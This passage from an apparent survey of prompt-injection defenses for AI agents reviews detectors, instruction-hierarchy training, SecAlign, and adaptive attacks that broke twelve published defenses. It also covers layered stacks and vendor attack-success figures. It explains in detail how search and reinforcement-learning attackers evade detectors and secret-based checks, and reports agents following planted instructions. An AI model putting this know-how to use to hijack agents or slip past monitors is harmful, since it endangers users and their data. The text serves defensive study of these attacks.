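False alarms also accumulate when a detector makes many checks. Some detectors divide a document into short, overlapping stretches of text, called windows, and flag the whole document if any window looks hostile. If each of N windows has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole document is

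1 − (1 − p)^N

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies this formula to a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. A false-alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. To keep the document's rate at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one window in 40,000. The formula assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. Windows that share text will often raise false alarms together, so the true rate for a document is probably lower.

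The same calculation applies to an agent that reads many separate texts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, 39% of harmless tasks with 50 outputs will have at least one false alarm.

### Marking untrusted text

Developers can show the model which texts to distrust instead of filtering them out. In a technique called spotlighting, software puts markers around untrusted text or changes its appearance, and the developer instructs the model to treat that text as data. This requires no training. But *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it relies on the model to follow the developer's instructions when the untrusted text contains competing ones.

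*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines marking with training. Its software puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers. Ordinary code deletes any copies of these markers from the data, so an attacker can't use them to fake the start of a new section. This deletion is an enforced limit, because nothing the model does can change it.

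The markers alone don't make a model ignore instructions in the data section, so the researchers trained it to ignore them. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an extra instruction to any data an example contained, and the correct answer did not respond to that instruction.

The most effective handwritten attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended models. After training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. But attacks that software optimized for each task still succeeded 58% of the time against one model. In those cases, the model followed the attack text even though it was still in the section marked as data.

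### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

StruQ has only two levels, instructions and data. In April 2024, two months after its first version, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed a longer ranking at OpenAI. The developer's system message came first, then the user's messages, with tool output at the bottom. They built two main types of training example:

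- For compatible instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to give the answer that fit the whole request.
- For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not continue.

To create conflicting instructions in web pages, researchers trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for misleading the first. The first model then learned to give the answer it would have given without the planted instructions.

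The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. The hierarchy examples improved the model's resistance to attacks, including types not in the training data. They also worked far better than describing the ranking in the system message. The trained model did worse on two tests with harmless requests designed to look suspicious.

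A later method, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers. Suppose the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the name of a dish followed by an unrelated question about yoga. The recipe is the preferred answer, and an answer about yoga is the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(g / g₀) − log(b / b₀)])

Here g is the probability that the model gives the preferred answer, b is the probability that it gives the rejected one, and g₀ and b₀ are the same probabilities before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.46 if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely.

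The formula doesn't define a hostile instruction, so the model has to infer from the examples what the preferred answers have in common, and it can draw the wrong conclusion. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign's examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. A model trained on them learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer.

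A model trained with planted instructions always at the end completed 15.5% of harmless tasks in AgentDojo, down from 59.8% before training. Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning raised completion to 84.5%. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against this second version, down from 14.7% before training. A test of security alone would have missed the first version's low completion rate, because a model that takes no action is very hard to hijack.

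### Hierarchy training in 2026

OpenAI's newer training set, presented in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), ranks system messages highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages. Each training task combines a simple high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a certain number, with a lower-ranking message designed to make the model break it. An attacking model writes that message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it several times. A short program then checks whether the model's answer obeyed the rule, and the model gets a reward if it did.

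Grading with a program avoids using another language model as judge, which the trained model could learn to fool. It also limits the training to rules that code can check, so OpenAI's researchers had to find out whether what the model learned would carry over to other situations.

Instruction-hierarchy training raised the average resistance of a version of GPT-5-Mini across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on a fixed internal test of planted instructions rose from 44% to 100%, but human attackers who could revise their attempts still beat it on some tasks. Users' preference for its answers fell slightly.

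Some of the training tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost its reward if it refused them. Training without these tasks raised average resistance slightly, to 95.7%, but lowered the model's score for handling harmless requests correctly from 95% to 83%. Training therefore involves the same compromise as setting a detector's threshold, but developers make it by choosing examples and can't adjust it afterwards by changing one number.

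Other researchers have tried to fill gaps in these examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on a five-level hierarchy and gives more weight to severe violations, such as a tool output that overrides a platform's safety rules.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues noticed in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two complete tasks. They built 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user's message each contain an instruction to process the other. The system message might contain an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message contains one to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The correct response is the user's message,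 unchanged, inside tags.

Training on these artificial puzzles helped two small models with realistic tasks. The share of their normal performance that they kept when given a conflicting instruction rose by 34.3 percentage points for one and 19.4 for the other. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to the newly trained models, so the gains may be smaller against a determined attacker.

### Instructions that an agent should follow

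An agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds, such as those in the documentation for an unfamiliar tool. If a user asks it to install a program, it may have to run the commands in the program's instruction file, but running them would be a mistake if the user only wanted a description of the program. A detector that sees only the file can't tell the two requests apart.

Training has the same problem. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool output, and acknowledged that later versions would need refinement. Guo and colleagues use a more flexible rule. It starts with all possible answers and goes through the sources from most to least trusted, keeping only the answers that satisfy each source's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores the conflicting instructions and moves to the next source.

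Read literally, this rule permits some attacks. If a user asks for a summary and a web page contains an instruction to send a copy of it to a stranger, the agent can follow both without conflict. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by also rejecting instructions unrelated to the task. But an agent may need to take steps the user never mentioned, so someone has to decide which steps belong to the task.

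### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this problem has no general solution. Their example is an email whose sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the department head did approve it. An agent that ignores every such statement is safe from false ones but fails to process genuine refunds.

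Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to an agent's actions. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it was shared. An attacker can lie about any of these details, and the lie need not look like an instruction.

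The proof compares a situation where an action is appropriate with one where an attacker has made it look appropriate. The two look identical to the agent, so it must act with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

The proof is correct, but the researchers stress that it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. If the agent can check the approval in a reliable record or ask the user, the situations no longer look the same. The main disagreement is about how many requests will remain impossible to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that such requests will become more common as agents work more independently, but the proof does not establish this.

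Even when the agent can't check a request, carrying out an attack and blocking a genuine request rarely do equal harm. Let q be the chance that a request of this kind is an attack, H the harm if the agent carries out an attack, and L the loss if it blocks a genuine request. The average harm from acting is q × H, and the average loss from blocking is (1 − q) × L. If one such request in 10,000 is an attack, blocking is better only when H is more than 9,999 times L. An agent might reasonably confirm a meeting on someone's word but ask before it transfers money.

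The researchers also tested existing defenses on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair said that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of PromptGuard had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, which is close to chance. But the detectors were trained on much cruder attacks, and they saw only the emails, not what the user had authorized. The result shows that a detector can't learn from text alone what the user has authorized, but it is only weak evidence of how well these detectors catch the attacks they were built for.

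A second test also gave the model the user's request, which was only for a summary, so the agent should not have sent any email. When the email claimed permission, an ordinary Llama model sent one in 54% of cases, and a version with Meta-SecAlign training did so in 88%. The researchers suggest that the training may have taught the model to resist obvious planted instructions without teaching it to judge whether an action is permitted.

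Some of these errors are easier to prevent. In another test, a colleague's message combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a request to contact someone outside the organization, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user stated that outside messages needed approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

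Another partial defense, from He and colleagues, trains a model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's task. An attacker can't change that task by rewording a planted instruction. In tests, each of six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The method should help most when the planted task is unrelated to the user's, but some attacks closely match what the user asked for. For example, if the user has asked the agent to process approved refunds, a refund with a forged approval fits that task.

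## Twelve published defenses tested against attackers who adapt

He and colleagues tested their defense with attacks that adapt to it. Developers of earlier defenses had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones, and many reported attack success rates near zero. In October 2025, Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defenses with stronger attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and Carlini had also worked on the 2015 study of strict CFI. They got past all twelve defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

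### Four kinds of attacker

An adaptive attack is a loop. The attacker tries some texts, judges how close each came to the goal, keeps the best and writes new ones based on them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's internal calculations to work out which words to change. It needs full access to the model. The researchers found this method unreliable and used it against only one defense.
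- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model gets a reward when its texts work and improves with training. It also received the description of each defense's method from the published paper.
- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising texts, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. Against detectors, it also received the detector's score for each text.
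- **People.** More than 500 participants entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which defense was present, if any.

The researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defense. They ran the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and counted a scenario as broken if any text succeeded within the 800 queries. The search's success rates are therefore higher than the chance that a single attempt works.

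### Prompts, training and detectors

Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios on three of the four models tested. The 1% figure overstates spotlighting's effect because it comes from a model that already had Meta-SecAlign training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with spotlighting and 30% without it. The third defense, RPO, adds a prompt meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves, but attacks on it succeeded 96% to 98% of the time.

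Defenses that rely on training did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tested against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks learned to resist little beyond those attacks. Robustness improved meaningfully only when training kept generating new attacks against the current model. OpenAI's IH-Challenge, published the following year, trains models this way.

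The four detectors were PromptGuard, Protect AI, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against each of the first three and in 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a detector could not have caught them without flagging many more ordinary texts.

The table gives AgentDojo results for two models and includes MELON, a defense that relies on a hidden check. The median number of queries is calculated only from scenarios where the search eventually succeeded.

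| Defense | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Median queries, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
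| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

### How many tries it took

Nasr and colleagues wrote that they wanted to know whether each defense was effective, not how hard it was to break, so the query counts are their closest measure of attacker effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed for a break from 13 to 46, and spotlighting raised it by one. Thirty-three extra queries are a small obstacle for a program that runs unattended. PIGuard also cut the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The choice of model mattered more than the defense. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense took a median of 58 queries to break, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro with any of the defenses in the table.

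These counts cover only part of D, the effort needed for a first working attack. They leave out work such as building the search program and getting access to a similar agent to practice on. They also don't measure R, the effort needed for each further target, because the search looked for a new text in every scenario.

People did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors the participants because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

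The competition also recorded the success rate of individual submissions, but these figures are hard to interpret. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON, while the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. A detector is unlikely to make an agent that much easier to hijack, so the rise may reflect who took part and how much they had practiced.

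### Checks that rely on a secret

Two of the twelve defenses hide something from the attacker, as a stack canary does. DataSentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed the model's behavior, and DataSentinel flags the text.

MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's real request and then with a request to summarize the tool output instead. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, it is probably following instructions in the tool output, so MELON raises an alarm.

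The reinforcement-learning attacker evaded DataSentinel in every case and made the target model do a different task from the one assigned. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The attack goes undetected as long as the detector model can still repeat its secret key. The attacker therefore never needs to know the key, unlike someone guessing a stack canary, and a longer key would not help.

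MELON relies on a second run that an attacker might not know about. When the attacker didn't know, the search still broke 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the first run. An attacker who knew MELON's published design broke 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped some attacks, but a published defense loses that advantage.

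He and colleagues later tested both defenses on two small models with six kinds of adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 32.1% with no defense, 27.9% with DataSentinel and 20.8% with MELON. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded slightly more often with either defense than with none. MELON may therefore make attacks harder on some models, but the benefit is small and inconsistent.

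### Attackers with six rounds

The 2025 tests gave attackers generous computing power and used models that are now more than a year old. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defenses by their percentages, because the researchers mostly followed each defense's original test. The percentages therefore count different kinds of failure, such as a model producing a forbidden answer or an agent sending an unauthorized email.

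*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker much more. The attacker is a program that has six rounds to improve a planted text. It is given the general types of defense in use but not the specific one it faces, and its only feedback is how often each text worked. The same text also has to work for several different user requests. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

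| Defense | Harmless tasks completed | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 44% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 65% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 60% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some adaptive rates are lower than the static ones because the program had to produce a new text even where an old one worked better, while a real attacker could use either.

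PIGuard stopped every static attack, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The success rate was already 26.0% after two rounds and rose only to 30.8% after twelve. When the attacking program also received PIGuard's scores, its success rate fell to 23.4%, because it wrote texts that passed the detector but no longer persuaded the agent. More information about a defense therefore does not always help an attacker with a small budget.

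Attack success also varied with the user's request. Against PIGuard, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page, and 17.3% of the time when the request was fully specified. The first figure comes from only 24 attack cases, but the difference makes sense because an open-ended request lets an attacker present the planted task as ordinary data that the agent was asked to act on.

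Progent, DRIFT, ROPE and CaMeL resisted the attacks better. They limit what the agent may do, so they don't depend only on recognizing hostile text. CaMeL blocked every attack on this model, but the agent completed only 26% of harmless tasks. ROPE and Progent reduced task completion far less. However, the attacks ran for only six rounds, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly tested defenses of this kind against fixed attacks.

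The success rate of attacks again depended heavily on the model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time with no added defense. PIGuard lowered this to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 70% to 47%.

An attacker may also need access to the model they want to attack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that attack texts optimized on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. When their search program could query GPT-5 directly, it succeeded in 30% of cases within four independent attempts. Developers can make querying the model to search for attacks slower or riskier for attackers by limiting and monitoring access.

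### Misleading pop-ups

Web agents often work from screenshots, so attackers can also use what a page displays. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built mock web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups. Each pop-up had a button that led to a harmful download or an attacker's page, but the screenshot did not show the destination. They tested agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacking program had up to ten rounds to revise each page.

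Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent, averaged across the defenses. But the unmodified pop-ups succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time with no defense, so these averages mainly reflect how vulnerable the underlying model, Qwen3-VL-8B, already was.

The few defenses that worked against the fixed pages better show how much adaptation helps attackers. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, held the attack success rate to 15.9% on the agent that also received page elements, but adaptation raised it to 80.6%. On the screenshot-only agent, adaptation raised the rate against DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, from 60.9% to 88.3%.

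Pages optimized against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two other models, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%, so R was low. This does not contradict the result from Hofer and colleagues, who tried to transfer attacks from small models to a much stronger one. Both results fit the Gray Swan competition, where attacks transferred more easily from strong models to weaker ones than from weak to strong.

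Zhang and colleagues then retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. It stopped all the fixed attacks, but also raised alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

### Training on more varied attacks

He and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained an agent's model on attacks generated by another model. The attacking model was rewarded only for success, so it settled on two patterns that worked. Training on its attacks made those patterns succeed less often, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore began to reward the attacking model for finding new strategies as well.

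They combined this training with their check on whether each action follows from the user's task. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, the average success rate was 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 12.5% and 5.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The worst result was 7.5%, or three of 40 cases. On Qwen3-4B, successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds, up from 11 with Meta-SecAlign, so the attacks that still worked seem to have required more effort.

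It also had drawbacks. On Qwen3-4B, the agent completed 55.8% of users' tasks under adaptive attack, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign, partly because it sometimes rejected outside information it needed. In some successful attacks, the model correctly described the planted task as untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

In tests of seven existing defenses on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that the most successful static attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 that the researchers selected because the undefended model was vulnerable to them.

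Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time in these tests, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached. They attacked a larger model and allowed the search up to 800 queries per scenario, so a low rate under one adaptive test does not rule out a high rate under a stronger one. The same caution applies to the new method, which its own developers tested. Ma and colleagues cite a precedent in image recognition, where a 2020 study broke thirteen defenses whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

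### A check in ordinary code

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a chatbot whose standing instructions contained three secrets. The attacker was the user, so this was not agent hijacking, but several of the defenses were similar. An attacking model sent ten messages per round and revised its approach after each round. The researchers compared nine configurations, including one with no defense.

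All five single defenses that tried to filter the user's messages or relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed:

| Defense | Round of serious leak | Approximate messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter with rules and a classifier | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking of sources written into the instructions | 247 | 2,470 |
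| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 | 2,770 |

Some defenses lasted up to seven times as long as others, which simply calling them all "broken" would hide. The failures also came suddenly. After 25 rounds, the longest-lasting defense had leaked only harmless fragments, in 0.4% of attacks, so a short test would have given little warning.

A check written in ordinary code compares each answer with the text of the instructions and blocks the answer if any part matches. The researchers recorded no leaks in six runs of 5,000 messages each, three with this check alone and three with it combined with the other defenses. When they removed the check from the combined version, 23 of 5,000 messages produced a leak, but all the leaks scored too low to have contained a complete secret.

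The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers detected leaks by matching text, much as the check did. A reworded or encoded secret could have passed the check without being counted as a leak. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. Still, the experiment illustrates an advantage of enforced limits. An attacker can't persuade a text comparison to ignore a match, although the comparison catches only the leaks its rule covers.

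### Newer models and stronger attackers

By late 2026, some leading models had become much harder to hijack with known attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's human competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The only public adaptive attack program they could reproduce also rarely worked, even on the previous generation of models.

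Their team at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, in which several teams of AI agents search in parallel for an attack text that works, share notes and see one another's best attempts. They tested it on 100 simulated tasks against four versions of Gemini and several open models. The attacker could still reliably get models to follow instructions in tool output, including models that had seemed robust in earlier tests. Every target was less resistant to more capable attacking models.

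The researchers made the attacker's job easier in two ways. They turned off the protections that normally surround Gemini, and the planted instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a health measurement. A model that follows such an instruction might still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. The researchers chose harmless actions to measure whether a model ignores instructions in tool output, separately from whether it recognizes harm.

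The attacking program saves successful texts and the strategies behind them in a database, and later searches can start from them. D could therefore fall with each success, as it did when researchers built tools for return-oriented programming. For now, most researchers keep their attack programs private to prevent misuse, so other attackers have to do more of the development themselves.

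## Several defenses combined in deployed agents

Companies that sell agents rarely rely on a single defense. Suppose an agent has a detector that scans incoming text, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, and a check on each action before it runs. Tested alone, each of these layers misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

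Independence means that an attack that passes the detector is no more likely than any other to fool the model. But an attack subtle enough to pass one may well be subtle enough to pass both. Suppose half of the attacks that pass the detector also fool the model, and 80% of those also pass the action check. The share that gets through is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 4% chance per attempt, that rises to about 87%.

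Developers who test each layer separately can't tell these two situations apart, because each layer misses 10% of attacks in both. They have to run the same attacks through the whole stack and count how many get past every layer.

Layers that flag the same actions interrupt users less often, but they also give less protection than one would expect from their number. If three layers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, together they interrupt about 3% of those actions when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 1% when they all flag the same ones.

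### Why layers miss the same attacks

DEP and ASLR fail for different reasons, so an attacker who gets around one still has to deal with the other. But most layers around an agent fail because a language model misjudges a text. Munirathinam found that the widely used open-source detectors all combine handwritten patterns, classifiers trained on labeled attacks, and comparison with a store of known attacks. Classifiers trained on the same public collections are likely to miss the same attacks.

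Munirathinam therefore argues for detectors that measure different things, so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once. One looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document. Another finds reworded versions of known attacks using a method that biologists use to align genetic sequences.

In a small test, the style detector went from catching all of the attacks to catching none after the attacker adapted to it. The full set of detectors still caught all 20 of the adapted attacks, or 14 of 20 without its trained classifier. This only partly supports the argument, because the attacker had adapted to the style detector and not to the full set. The alignment detector also went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to catching none once an attacker studied how it worked.

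A second test used 50 business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased planted instructions. The style detector, which had a perfect score on the artificial documents built to test it, caught none of the 30. A stack combining it with the alignment detector and the fixed rules caught 22.

### A layered defense, measured

The most detailed measurement of combined layers concerns jailbreaks rather than agent hijacking. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested three combined defenses on two small open models, using 300 harmful requests. Two defenses changed the input, by putting markers around the user's text and adding a reminder of the safety rules. The third checked the output by having the same model reread its answer in a fresh context without the attacker's message, and replace the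 answer with a refusal if it looked harmful.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with one fixed prompt per request, and when another language model could write up to ten.

| Defense | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Markers | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
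| Both, plus answer check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, adding the reminder to the markers helped little. If the two had worked independently, together they would have let through about 13.9% of the fixed attack prompts. They let through 18.3%, only two points less than the markers alone. Adding the answer check lowered the rate to 9.7%.

Under the ten-attempt attack on Qwen, 73% of the requests that broke the markers also broke the reminder. The reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap would have been about 60% if the failures were unrelated. The failures are therefore correlated, but only moderately. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both defenses add an instruction about how to treat the user's text and rely on the model to keep obeying it while reading that text. The answer check doesn't depend on this, since the attacker's message is no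 longer present when the check runs.

The full stack depends on the model's own judgment. Moving from fixed prompts to ten attempts raised the attack success rate against it by 35 points on Qwen and 8 on Llama, and the researchers attribute the difference between the models to how well each recognizes harm in its own answers. On Llama, they could not establish that the full stack was better than the reminder alone.

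Hiding the model's replies from the attacker helped little, because most of the attacker's gain came from trying again. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, an attacker that learned only whether each attempt had failed succeeded on 41, compared with 48 for one that could read the replies.

The stack also increased wrongful refusals on 250 harmless prompts written to look harmful, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of these refusals came from the input defenses, which suggests that a different combination could refuse fewer harmless requests.

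To spare ordinary users the other defenses, an earlier version of the design used a classifier to decide which requests needed them. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Any stack in which one layer decides whether the others run has the same weakness, because harmful requests that the first layer misses never reach the rest.

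### The layers around commercial agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers the two detectors described earlier, one for tool output and one for actions. The tool-output detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, run in many of its products. Auto mode, which adds the action detector, is now the default in Claude Code. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both independently, because one inspects what the agent reads and the other inspects what it does.

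The two defenses look at different things, but an attack that makes the agent do something close to what the user asked for could pass both, because neither the text nor the action would stand out. Whether their misses are statistically independent would have to be measured.

The other large developers have described similar arrangements. In June 2025, Google described defenses that use classifiers to detect hostile text, remind the model to keep to the user's task, remove suspicious links, and ask for confirmation before risky actions. In December 2025, it announced that a separate model would review the Chrome agent's planned actions without seeing the web page. In July 2025, Microsoft listed spotlighting, a detector called Prompt Shields, user consent, and fixed blocks on known ways of sending data out among its defenses. OpenAI trains the agent in its Atlas browser against attacks found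 by an automated attacker, and the agent asks the user before steps such as sending an email.

These stacks mix fallible judgments with some enforced limits, such as the fixed blocks. None of the four companies presents its stack as complete. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### With and without probes

Anthropic's card gives attack success rates with the probes on and off. The attacker was Shade, a program from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. All four models below had extended reasoning turned on.

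| Model | Attempts that succeed, no probes | Same, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

These figures come close to the number needed to calculate the combined effect of the layers. With the probes on, roughly 22% of the attacks that would have fooled Fable 5.1 still succeeded, as did roughly 15% of those that would have fooled Opus 5. The probes therefore stop most attacks that get past the model. But Shade had not adapted to the newer models, and a larger share could pass the probes if an attacker trained against them. The action detector, a further layer, might stop some of the remaining attacks.

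The benefit looks smaller when the attacker has many tries. For Fable 5.1, the probes removed 78% of the successful attempts but protected only 13 of the 31 scenarios that had been breakable without them. The chance of success must have differed widely between scenarios, as in CAISI's repeated attacks. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would break about 98% of the scenarios, but only 45% were broken.

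Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know less about their target than Shade did, and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. But it also notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to make all their attempts on one person.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have been easier to hijack. According to February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood every attack.

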